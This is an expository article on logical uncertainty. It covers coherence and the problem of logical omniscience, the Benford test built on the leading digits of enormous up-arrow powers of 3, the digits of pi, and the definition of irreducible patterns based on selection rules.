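# Pseudorandom sequences and the Benford test as benchmarks for predictors under logical uncertainty

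## Uncertainty about facts that a computation could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from what a person knows, but which that person has not worked out. The standard example is a distant digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes its 10^100th decimal digit, but the calculation is far too long to carry out, so someone asked whether that digit is a 7 can only give odds. Statisticians and philosophers have discussed such cases since at least the 1960s. More recently, researchers have used them to build benchmarks for programs that must state a probability before they could compute the answer. One such benchmark is the Benford test, which Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, and which uses the first digits of enormous powers of 3.

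Most people who know a little about pi would say the probability that its 10^100th digit is a 7 is one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, pointed out that this answer has little justification. At the time, mathematicians had not proved that pi is normal in base 10, which would mean that every block of digits appears, in the long run, as often as in a random string. Even a proof would not have made the digit random, because it is a fixed digit that either is or is not a 7. Computing pi as far as that digit is also impractical. In November 2025 the technology outlet StorageReview reached 314 trillion digits after running a single server for 110 days, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. At that average pace, a little under three trillion digits a day, reaching position 10^100 would take more than 10^87 days.

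Someone unsure about a digit of pi needs only time to work it out, not a new observation of the kind that would settle whether it will rain tomorrow. Many opinions in mathematics are held under the same kind of uncertainty. Before any divisibility tests, Yuan (2016) would give a huge number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, roughly the density of primes near N. For a number around 10^100, that is 0.4%. Mathematicians also judge how likely a conjecture is to be true before anyone has proved it, and Yuan gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but could not say by how much.

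### Why the probability axioms allow only 0 and 1

Write P(A) for the probability someone gives to the sentence A. For mathematical sentences, Yuan states the axioms of probability like this:

- A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Logicians call an assignment coherent if it satisfies all of these axioms. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so the last axiom gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and P(B) cannot be smaller than P(A). Garrabrant and colleagues applied this in 2017 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and the claim probability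 0, so a coherent reasoner cannot assign the claim a probability of 1/10 in either case.

A coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute, however long the shortest proof is. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Coherent assignments correspond exactly to probability distributions over models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Yuan attributes this result to the logician Haim Gaifman. Every theorem of the axioms holds in every model, so its probability is 1 under any such distribution. A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the continuum hypothesis in standard set theory, but not about a digit of pi, which the axioms settle.

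The usual defence of the axioms is Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's argument that someone whose probabilities break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a person who has not computed a certain digit sells a ticket for each possible value, at ten cents each, that pays a dollar if the digit has that value. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 3 can buy the ticket on 3 and be certain of a ninety-cent profit. Garrabrant and colleagues recount the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that avoiding every such loss is an implausibly strong standard, because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks. A person would have to know all logical facts to be safe from every such bookmaker.

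Omniscience also rules out a kind of learning that mathematicians often do. The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment on Yuan's article, imagined someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that at height zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the area of a ring but had not noticed that the formula gives it. Suppose a correct formula is certain to pass this check, and the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway is 0.1. Then the probability of passing was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and seeing the formula pass raises confidence in it to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. This is an ordinary Bayesian update, but it requires the person to have been unsure whether the formula would pass. A coherent reasoner already assigns the result probability 0 or 1, so learning it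 cannot change the reasoner's confidence in the formula.

### Savage's question and the replies to it

In the theory of personal probability, a probability measures a person's readiness to bet. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who did most to develop the theory, raised a difficulty for it in 1967. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose a correct guess wins $10. A blind guess is worth about $1 and a computed answer $10, so the computation is worth doing only if it costs less than about $9. Any sensible person would make that comparison, but the theory has no term for the cost of thinking. Savage asked whether one could add such a term, "or would that entail paradox?"

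Ian Hacking opened a reply published the same year, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, with this question and argued that the difficulty applies to all logical consequence. He proposed tying the axioms to what a person knows. Someone may know A, and know that A implies B, and still not have put the two together. Hacking's version does not require a person's P(B) to be at least as large as their P(A) until they know that A implies B.

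The British statistician I. J. Good came to a similar position by amending an earlier rule. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good's rule was that P(E|H), the probability of E given H, equals 1 whenever H implies E, whether or not anyone has noticed the implication, provided that H is not itself almost impossible. In a 1977 paper on computer chess, Good relaxed this rule to allow for "dynamic probabilities", which change through thinking alone. For example, the rules of chess and the position on the board already determine whether White can force a win, yet a player's probability of a win moves up and down during the analysis. The 1950 book also helps explain what "one in ten" could mean for the digit of pi, which is not random. Good gave numerical probabilities their meaning by comparison with a perfect pack of cards, and only the cards need to be random for the comparison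 to work. Giving the digit claim a probability of one tenth then means being as confident of it as of drawing one named card from a shuffled pack of ten.

Gaifman, whose work in the 1960s had helped define coherence, returned to the subject in 2004 with *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He proposed requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences and the deductions that a reasoner can make among them. A theorem whose proof uses sentences outside that set can then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

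These proposals permit a probability of one in ten, which the original axioms do not, but they don't require it. Hacking's weakened axioms also let a person give 1/2 to "the digit is a 7" and 1/2 to "the digit is a 3", since this violates no implication that the person knows of. In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues criticized the whole approach of suspending P(A) ≤ P(B) until someone has proved that A implies B, because it leaves open which probabilities to give in the meantime. They wanted a further requirement that a reasoner with no better knowledge should go by the rate at which similar claims are true. For a far digit of pi, this gives each possible value a probability of about 10%, as long as there is no efficient way to guess the digits.

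### Time limits, numbered sentences and scores

A bounded reasoner is a predictor, here a program, that must answer within a stated limit on computing time, measured in elementary steps. The axioms are usually ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A sentence is provable if a proof of it from the axioms exists, refutable if its negation is provable, and decidable if it is either provable or refutable. Every claim about a particular digit of pi is decidable, because a long enough calculation, written out line by line, proves or refutes it.

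Sentences are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them all, for instance by listing them shortest first and alphabetically within each length. A question is then a number N, and a forecaster is a program M that takes N and returns M(N), its probability that sentence N is true. The time bound T(N) is the number of steps M may take on question N. If T(N) = N², M may take a million steps on sentence 1,000. Longer sentences come later in the list, so M has more time for them, though often far too little to settle them.

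There are two common ways to grade such forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability q, a fraction q are true. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. For any digit of pi, exactly one of the ten claims "it is 0" through "it is 9" is true. A forecaster who gives each claim probability 0.1 is off by 0.9 on the true claim and by 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09. The table compares this score with those of some other policies, averaged over many digits on the assumption that all ten values are equally frequent.

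| Policy for the ten claims | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the digit, then give 1 to the true claim and 0 to the rest | Yes | 0 |
| Give 0.1 to each claim | Yes | 0.09 |
| Give 0 to each claim | No | 0.10 |
| Pick one value blindly, give it 1 and the rest 0 | No | 0.18 |
| Give 0.5 to each claim | No | 0.25 |

Computing the digit and assigning it a probability of one in ten without knowing anything about it are equally well calibrated, but computing it gets a better Brier score. One in ten can therefore be the best answer only for a forecaster who has no time to compute, and under a theory that leaves out the time limit, it is never the best answer.

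### The change of question in 2015

Much of the earlier formal work let a program revise its probability for a sentence forever and judged only the value it settled on. Garrabrant and colleagues noted in 2015 that this makes decidable sentences easy. A program can start from any guess, search through all possible proofs, and jump to 1 or 0 when it finds a proof or a refutation. The only difficulty left is choosing values for sentences that ZFC leaves undecided. They instead required the program to output a single probability M(N) within a time limit that depends on N. With this limit, the difficulty lies in decidable sentences, such as those about the digits of pi.

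A time limit alone is not enough to test a program's predictions, because a program can have the correct answer to any single sentence, or to each of the first million, written into it and print 1 or 0 at once. We also cannot tell from one digit whether a probability of one in ten was a good forecast for it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore judge a program by the limit of its answers along an infinite sequence of questions, because a finite store of memorised answers does not affect that limit.

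For pi, the sequence could be "the 10th digit is a 7", "the 100th digit is a 7", "the 1,000th digit is a 7" and so on through the powers of ten. Written with exponents, the sentences hardly grow in length, but the position of the digit grows tenfold at each step, so a moderate time bound such as N² soon becomes too short for any known way of computing the digit. If no faster method predicts these digits, the requirement is only that the program's probabilities tend to 1/10. A limit doesn't constrain any finite part of the sequence, so a program could meet this requirement and still give a probability of 0.9 to a 7 in position 10^100, which is the hundredth sentence in the sequence.

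## The test sequences: leading digits of huge powers and digits of pi

A sequence of yes-or-no questions makes a good test for a bounded reasoner if the answers are yes at a known rate and no fast program can work them out. Ordinary powers of 3 begin with a 1 at a known rate, but their first digits are easy to compute. Digits of pi take more work to compute, but nobody has proved how often each digit occurs. The Benford test uses powers of 3 so large that no computer could work out their first digits, and it relies on the assumption that they begin with a 1 at the same rate as ordinary powers.

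### Benford's law for powers of 3

Many collections of numbers approximately follow Benford's law, under which the leading digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). This is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. For powers of 3, the law has a short proof.

The base-10 logarithm of 3^13 = 1,594,323 is about 6.2026. The whole part is 6, so the number has seven digits. The fractional part, 0.2026, determines the digits, because 10^0.2026 is about 1.594. A number therefore begins with the digit d exactly when the fractional part of its logarithm lies between log10(d) and log10(d + 1). For a leading 1, that range runs from log10(1) = 0 to log10(2), which is about 0.30103.

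The base-10 logarithm of 3^n is n × log10(3), or n × 0.47712..., and its fractional part determines the leading digit of 3^n. log10(3) is irrational, because if it were a fraction p/q, then 3^q would equal 10^p, but 3^q is odd and 10^p is even. Hermann Weyl proved that the multiples of an irrational number have equidistributed fractional parts. *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions* (Bailey and Crandall, 2000) defines this to mean that the share of fractional parts landing between any two points a and b, with a < b, tends to b − a. The fractional parts that give a leading 1 form an interval of length 0.30103, so in the long run 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. The interval for digit d has length log10(d + 1) − log10(d) = log10(1 + 1/d), which is Benford's law.

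The first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, already come close:

| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count among 3^1 to 3^20 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benford's law, times 20 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The order of the digits is nothing like random, though. From 3^9 to 3^21, every odd power begins with a 1 and no even power does. Multiplying by 9 adds 0.954 to the base-10 logarithm, which lowers its fractional part by 0.046, so the odd powers take several steps to cross the interval, 0.301 wide, where the leading digit is 1.

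The fractional part of n log10(3) is quick to compute directly, so no one needs to spot such patterns. For 3^1,000,000, the product is 477,121.2547, and 10^0.2547 is about 1.80, so this 477,122-digit number begins with a 1. The calculation needs log10(3) to only a few more decimal places than n has digits, and a laptop could do it instantly for a hundred-digit n. Someone who always gives a 30.1% probability that the first digit is 1 is well calibrated but has an average Brier score of about 0.21, while someone who does the multiplication scores 0.

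### Powers too large to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the powers of 3 but chose exponents that no computer could store. They wrote them in up-arrow notation, in which one arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so that 3↑k = 3^k, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. With ↑^n standing for n arrows, the rule is

3↑^n 1 = 3, and 3↑^n k = 3↑^(n−1) (3↑^n (k−1)).

The test uses the numbers 3↑^n 3:

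- 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑↑2) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

The first of these begins with a 2 and the second with a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third.

The method of logarithms fails after only a few levels of the tower, and 3↑↑↑3 has more than seven trillion levels. A tower of four threes is 3^7,625,597,484,987. Multiplying this exponent by log10(3), which is needed to only about 16 decimal places, gives 3,638,334,640,024.0997, so the number has about 3.6 trillion digits and begins 1.258. That number is the exponent in a tower of five threes, so the next step requires all 3.6 trillion of its digits and about as many digits of log10(3). This calculation would be enormous but not absurd, since the current record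 for pi is about 86 times as long. For a tower of six threes, just writing down how many decimal places of log10(3) are needed would take 3.6 trillion digits.

A question about a huge number can still be easy. Every number of the form 3↑^n 3 ends in a 7, for example. The last digits of the powers of 3 run 3, 9, 7, 1 and then repeat, so the last digit depends only on the remainder when the exponent is divided by 4. In 3↑^n 3 the exponent is an odd power of 3, such as 3 or 27, and an odd power of 3 always leaves remainder 3, which gives the third digit in the cycle. Longer versions of the argument give more of the final digits, such as the 2464195387 at the end of 3↑↑↑3. A reasoner who knows this arithmetic should be practically certain that the last digit is 7 for any n, even without being able to write the number down.

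There is no known shortcut of this kind for the first digit. Every number in the sequence has the form 3^(3^m), with m = 1 for 27 and m = 3 for 7,625,597,484,987. Its base-10 logarithm is 3^m × log10(3), and multiplying by 3^m moves the point m places to the right when log10(3) is written in base 3. The first digit of the number therefore depends on the base-3 digits of log10(3) just after place m. For 3↑↑↑3, m is a tower only two levels shorter than the number itself, so the Benford test, like the question about pi, concerns very distant digits of a constant.

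Garrabrant and colleagues hypothesize that the first digits of the numbers 3↑^n 3 follow Benford's law. Weyl's theorem does not establish this, because it covers the exponents 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas the test uses an extremely sparse selection of them. Bailey and Crandall quote a theorem for a less sparse selection: the fractional parts of b^m × α, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are equidistributed exactly when α is normal to base b. So the numbers 3^(3^1), 3^(3^2), 3^(3^3) and so on would obey Benford's law if log10(3) were normal to base 3, but proofs of normality for constants of this kind are lacking. The numbers 3↑^n 3 are a vanishingly small part even of that sequence.

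### The exact test and its first version

Let s_n be the number of the sentence "The first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" in the list of all sentences. A program M passes the Benford test if

lim (n→∞) M(s_n) = log10(2) ≈ 0.30103

and M keeps within its time limit. For that limit, Garrabrant and colleagues take any increasing function T(N) that lies between N and 3↑^k N for some fixed k, and allow M a running time proportional to T(N) × N^4 × log T(N). The extra factors leave room for a predictor that simulates many other programs for T(N) steps each.

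This limit can be enormous. With k = 2, a program may run for 3↑↑N steps, a tower of N threes. But k stays fixed while the number of arrows in the questions grows, and the sentences hardly get longer, so 3↑^n 3 eventually exceeds the limit for any k. A test built on the towers 3↑↑n would lack this property, because a program allowed 3↑↑N steps could compute them.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the Benford test is easy to pass by cheating, because a programmer can write the answer into the program. A program that ignores the question and prints log10(2), to more decimal places as N grows, passes the test, but it also gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of about 30%. They wanted a program that reaches the right value "in a natural way", so they also defined a generalized Benford test. This test requires a program to reach the right probability for every irreducible pattern, which is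 their term for a sequence of sentences whose truth values look like independent tosses of a biased coin. Each pattern has its own probability.

The test first appeared in a 2015 blog post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which used the Ackermann numbers instead. John Conway and Richard Guy define the nth Ackermann number as n↑^n n in *The Book of Numbers*, so the first three are 1, 2↑↑2 = 4 and 3↑↑↑3. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is too, so its first digit is 1. A predictor therefore had to assign a probability of 1 to the first digit being 1 for those n, and log10(2) for all others. One reader objected that the Ackermann numbers have predictable properties, such as being even whenever n is even. The reply was that evenness depends only on the last digit, which the test doesn't use.

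Only six of the first 100,000 whole numbers are powers of 10, so the exception for them barely affects how often the sentence is true. A forecaster who answered 30.1% every time would look well calibrated despite missing a simple rule that settles some of the questions for certain. With a fixed base of 3, there is no such exception, because no power of 3 above 1 is a power of 10.

In the blog version, a predictor printed a string of random guesses, one bit for each sentence, instead of stating probabilities. Its probability for a sentence was the chance that it printed a 1 there. If it ran out of time, a fair coin flip determined the guess. The post also described a "weak" Benford test, in which the programmer knows in advance that only the sentences about Ackermann numbers will count. Its author believed that the first digits are pseudorandom, and invited anyone who doubted this to substitute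 another sequence.

### The digits of pi

A number is normal to base b if every block of k digits appears in its base-b expansion with limiting frequency 1/b^k. Bailey and Crandall wrote in 2000 that nobody had proved this for any fundamental constant in any base, although a number chosen at random is normal to every base with probability 1. Nobody had even shown that every finite block appears at least once. In December 2026 the normality of pi in base 10 was still only suspected, according to Eurasia Review's *Pi*.

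The numerical evidence for it is good. In April 2026 the mathematician Michael Kleber recorded in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences that all ten trillion blocks of thirteen digits had appeared within the first 294.4 trillion digits of pi, the last being 8683109988379. The search was possible because StorageReview's record calculation had become public the month before. If the digits were random, finding every block would be like buying random cards until a set is complete, and would take about 305 trillion digits on average, with a standard deviation of 13 trillion. The figure for pi is less than one standard deviation below that average. As Eurasia Review notes, a finite count proves nothing about longer blocks.

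A theorem from 2026 shows that pi resembles a random number in another respect. The irrationality exponent of a number measures how closely fractions can approximate it relative to the size of their denominators. It is 1 for a fraction, at least 2 for an irrational number, and exactly 2 for almost all real numbers. Cook (2026) reports in *Irrationality exponent of π* that OpenAI published a proof in September that the exponent of pi is 2. This has little bearing on the digits, since a number can have exponent 2 and be far from normal. The theorem does limit long runs of zeros, because cutting off pi's expansion just before such a run would give an unusually accurate fraction. But beyond some point in the expansion, it excludes only runs longer than roughly all the digits before them.

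Bailey and Crandall tried to explain why the digits look random, starting from a method for computing distant digits directly. In 1996 Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe had published a way to find a binary or base-16 digit of pi without finding the digits before it. It rests on the formula

π = Σ (1/16^n) × (4/(8n+1) − 2/(8n+4) − 1/(8n+5) − 1/(8n+6)), summed over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The method is easier to follow for the natural logarithm of 2, which is the sum of 1/(k × 2^k) over k = 1, 2, 3, .... To skip the first n binary digits, we multiply the sum by 2^n and discard the whole part. The terms up to k = n become 2^(n−k)/k. Since only their fractional parts matter, we can replace each numerator by its remainder on division by k, which we can compute quickly by repeated squaring. The later terms shrink so fast that a few are enough. For n = 6, the first six terms contribute 0.233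 after we drop the whole part, and the later ones add 0.128. The total is 0.361, or 0.010111... in binary, and these six binary digits are the seventh to twelfth of log 2.

The contribution of the first n terms obeys a simple rule. Call it x_n, start from x_0 = 0, and at each step double the previous value, add 1/n and discard the whole part:

x_n = (2 × x_(n−1) + 1/n) mod 1.

This gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.917, 0.033, 0.233 and so on. The contribution of the later terms in the series for log 2 tends to zero as n grows, so if these values are equidistributed, log 2 is normal to base 2. For pi, the multiplier is 16, and a more complicated fraction that also shrinks to zero replaces 1/n. Bailey and Crandall's Hypothesis A is that every sequence of this type either settles down around finitely many values or is equidistributed. They proved that it can settle down only if the constant is rational.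 Since pi and log 2 are irrational, the hypothesis would make both normal to base 2. It would not show that their decimal digits are equidistributed, because a number can be normal to base 2 without being normal to other bases.

Even a proof that pi is normal in base 10 would give only the rate at which each digit appears, and digits with a known rate can still be easy to predict. Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112..., lists the whole numbers in order and is provably normal in base 10. Finding its 10^100th digit takes a few minutes with pencil and paper. Numbers with up to 98 digits fill about 97.9% of the first 10^100 places, so the digit falls in a 99-digit number. Dividing the remaining places by 99 identifies that number and shows that the digit is its 46th, a 4. One in ten is therefore a poor probability for a 7 there, though it is reasonable for a 7 in the 10^100th place of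 pi.

No comparable shortcut is known for pi. The direct method takes somewhat more than n steps to reach the nth binary digit, but it uses very little memory, and by 2000 it had yielded the quadrillionth binary digit. Full calculations took another quarter of a century to get about that far. The record from May 2025, which ScienceAlert's *Pi Day* credits to Linus Media Group and the storage company Kioxia, is 300 trillion decimal digits, or about 997 trillion binary digits.

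The sentences "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, don't test many bounded reasoners, because those reasoners have time to compute the answer. Writing n out takes enough symbols that the sentence's own number N is larger than n. A program with N² steps therefore has more than n² steps to find the nth digit, and known methods need far fewer once n is large. Only a reasoner with much less time than n would find the question hard. If the positions are restricted to powers of ten, the digits become too hard to compute in N² steps, but not in 2^N. The leading digits of the up-arrow numbers are too hard to compute within any time limit of the form 3↑^k N, which is their main advantage over pi.

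### The parity of the number of prime factors

The Liouville function, from number theory, gives another sequence that looks like coin tosses, and mathematicians have recently proved much more about its balance than about that of the digits of pi. The function is +1 when a whole number has an even number of prime factors, counted with repeats, and −1 when it has an odd number. It is +1 for 10 = 2 × 5 and −1 for 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Of the numbers from 1 to 20, eight give +1 and twelve give −1, but in the long run the shares are equal, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Outwit Hidden Number Conspiracy* explains.

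The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the primes, is equivalent to the claim that the gap between the number of even and odd cases up to x grows more slowly than x^(1/2 + ε) for every positive ε. In x tosses of a fair coin, the typical gap between heads and tails is about the square root of x, or a million for a trillion tosses. The hypothesis therefore means that the parities balance about as well as coin tosses do, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of x.

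On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of Riemann's function that encode information about remainders. The proof is about 17 million lines long and can be checked by computer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four separate machine checks on it and reported no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, mathematicians had assumed for decades, without a proof, that the hypothesis was true.

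The generalized form extends the balance to arithmetic progressions. Among the numbers ending in 7, or those that leave remainder 2 on division by 5, the counts of numbers with an even and an odd number of prime factors also differ by only about the square root of x, so the last digit alone gives no lasting advantage in guessing the parity. The theorem has a similar consequence for primes. As Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, if we sort the primes up to x by remainder, the count in each group differs from its estimate by only about the square root of x. This supports using the 1/ln N estimate for untested numbers and adjusting it for the last digit.

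The likeness to a coin is not perfect. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, from 2 onwards, the even cases never outnumber the odd ones. This holds for every x up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number. The chance that heads would never take the lead in that many flips of a fair coin is about 1 in 40,000. The imbalance is still small enough to fit within the bound.

Balance along progressions also does not rule out a link between neighbouring numbers. In 1965 Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that knowing the parity for one number does not help predict it for the next. His conjecture concerns products of the Liouville function's values at neighbouring numbers, whereas the generalized Riemann hypothesis bounds sums of the function itself. Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł proved in 2015 that long clusters of one parity almost never occur. Terence Tao then proved a version of the conjecture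 that gives smaller numbers more weight, and Harald Helfgott and Radziwiłł later strengthened his result. The full conjecture was still open when Quanta Magazine described their work.

A more obvious weakness of the parity as a test for bounded reasoners is that it is easy to determine for some numbers. A prime has exactly one prime factor, so its count is odd, and fast programs can recognise primes. Every perfect square has an even count. A forecaster who gave probability 1/2 to "N has an even number of prime factors" for every N would be calibrated over all whole numbers, but would be ignoring a primality test that could settle the answer for roughly one number in 230 around 10^100.

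## What it means that no quick rule finds a pattern

Roughly, a set of sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if a share p of them is true and no fast program can pick out a subset with a different share. A program that picks sentences, called a selection rule, receives each sentence's number but not its truth value, and accepts or rejects the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their definition to exclude sequences like the parity of the number of prime factors, where a fast test settles infinitely many of the questions.

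### The definition

Let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. It is an irreducible pattern with probability p under these conditions:

- For every N in S, the axioms of ZFC prove or refute sentence N.
- Some program Z accepts N within T(N) steps exactly when N belongs to S.
- There is a constant c such that every program W and every m ≥ 3 satisfy the bound below, provided that W accepts at least m members of S, each within T(N) steps.

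|r(m,W) − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m

Here k(W) is the length of W in bits, and r(m,W) is the share of true sentences among the first m members of S that W accepts in time. The logarithms are natural, and m starts at 3 because log log 2 is negative and has no real square root.

The program Z ensures that a forecaster can quickly tell whether a question belongs to the pattern. Without this condition, the true Benford sentences alone would form a pattern with probability 1, although nobody knows which ones they are.

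The √m in the bound reflects how fast averages of coin tosses converge, since a hundred times as many tosses give a tenth of the deviation. The constant c allows for an unusual start to the sequence. It must be the same for every rule and every m, but it can be as large as necessary. Changing finitely many truth values therefore never makes an irreducible pattern reducible, though it may require a larger c.

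The factor k(W) allows larger deviations for longer programs, because a long program can contain answers. About 2,900 bits are enough to record which of the first 3,300 Benford sentences are true, if 30.1% of them are. A rule containing that record could accept only true sentences, about 1,000 of them, without having found any pattern. Even a short program can select an unusual subset by luck. There are about a million 20-bit programs, and if each selected a different 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads in the most extreme selection would probably differ from 1/2 by about 0.02, compared with a typical 0.005. A factor of √k(W) would be enough to allow for such luck, so k(W) is larger than luck alone requires.

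The table shows the bound for a 20-bit rule with c = 1 and p = 0.301, next to the typical deviation of a real coin with that bias.

| Sentences selected | Allowed deviation | Permitted share of true sentences | Typical deviation of a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.47 | any | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.3% to 59.9% | 0.0046 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 26.9% to 33.3% | 0.00046 |
| 100 million | 0.0034 | 29.8% to 30.4% | 0.000046 |

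The bound doesn't restrict the rule until it has selected about 1,600 sentences, because until then it allows differences of more than 0.70, and no share can differ from 0.301 by that much. The definition therefore places little restriction on any short stretch of questions, but a rule whose share stays at 31% will eventually break the bound, whatever c is.

### Why coin tosses stay within the bound

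After m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the share of heads typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/m), but larger gaps occasionally appear if the tossing goes on forever. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains, with probability 1 the share exceeds p by more than λ√(2p(1−p) log log m / m) infinitely often if λ is below 1, and only finitely often if λ is above 1. A bound of a constant divided by √m would therefore fail for a real coin, however large the constant. An extra factor of √(log log m) is just enough to prevent this, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that no bound that shrinks faster with m would work.

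The law covers one sequence of tosses, but the definition involves infinitely many rules. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent tosses of a coin with bias p decided which sentences in S were true, S would satisfy the bound with probability 1.

1. Fix one rule W. Its choices do not depend on the tosses, so the tosses it selects are also independent. For each m, divide the gap between the number of heads and mp by √(m log log m), and let Φ(W) be the largest value this ratio ever takes. By the law of the iterated logarithm, Φ(W) is finite with probability 1. For any small ε there is then a level a that Φ(W) exceeds with probability at most ε. The same level works for every rule.
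2. Suppose the ratio does rise above a. To go on and pass 2a + 1, the tosses after that moment must by themselves produce a ratio above a. They are fresh tosses, so this has probability at most ε, and the two events together have probability at most ε². Repeating the argument shows that each doubling of a + 1 squares the probability. Φ(W) reaches 2^ℓ × (a + 1) with probability at most ε^(2^ℓ).
3. Now group the programs by length, from 2^ℓ bits up to just under 2^(ℓ+1). There are fewer than 4^(2^ℓ) programs in the group. Take c = a + 1. Since k(W) is at least 2^ℓ, each program breaks the bound with probability at most ε^(2^ℓ), and the probability that any program in the group does so is at most (4ε)^(2^ℓ).

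With ε = 1/400, the probabilities for successive groups are at most 1/100, 1/10,000, 1/100,000,000 and so on, and these bounds add up to barely more than 1%. We can make the total as small as we like by choosing a smaller ε, which requires a larger c. So with probability 1, some c works for all rules at once.

### One probability for each pattern

A set cannot be an irreducible pattern with two different probabilities. One of the selection rules is a short program that accepts everything. Its length is fixed, so its bound shrinks to zero as m grows. The share of true sentences in the whole of S must therefore tend to p, and it can have only one limit.

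A sentence can belong to more than one pattern, but this doesn't give a forecaster conflicting targets in the limit, because patterns that share infinitely many sentences have the same probability. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are two such patterns, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The program that recognises S₂ is a selection rule for S₁ that selects exactly the common sentences, so their share of truths tends to p₁. With the roles reversed, the share tends to p₂, so p₁ = p₂. If the patterns have only finitely many sentences in common, their probabilities may differ, but this doesn't affect a test that depends only on limits.

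The definition allows p to be 0 or 1. The sentences "the last digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 7" are all true, so they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

### Von Mises's collectives and normal numbers

The idea of testing a sequence by selecting terms from it goes back to the applied mathematician Richard von Mises. In 1919 he proposed basing probability theory on random sequences, which he called collectives. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, state his two axioms for a sequence of heads and tails. The share of heads must tend to a limit p, and it must tend to the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... satisfies the first axiom with p = 1/2 but fails the second, because selecting every second term gives only 1s. Von Mises compared the second axiom to the experience of gamblers,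 who have found no system for choosing when to bet that beats the casino in the long run.

Unlike the rules of Garrabrant and colleagues, von Mises's rules may use the earlier results as well as the position, so "bet on the toss after a head" is a valid rule. Von Mises did not say precisely which rules count. If every mathematical function counts, one of them selects exactly the positions where heads occur, so no sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1 is a collective.

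One proposed solution was to allow only very simple rules. According to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009), Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper made equivalent suggestions for this between 1928 and 1935. Their rules select a term only when the terms just before it match a given block, such as 0, 1, 1. For p = 1/2, the sequences that pass are those that are normal in base 2. Von Mises rejected the suggestion because a simple recipe can produce such sequences, and he thought that nobody should be able to predict a random sequence.

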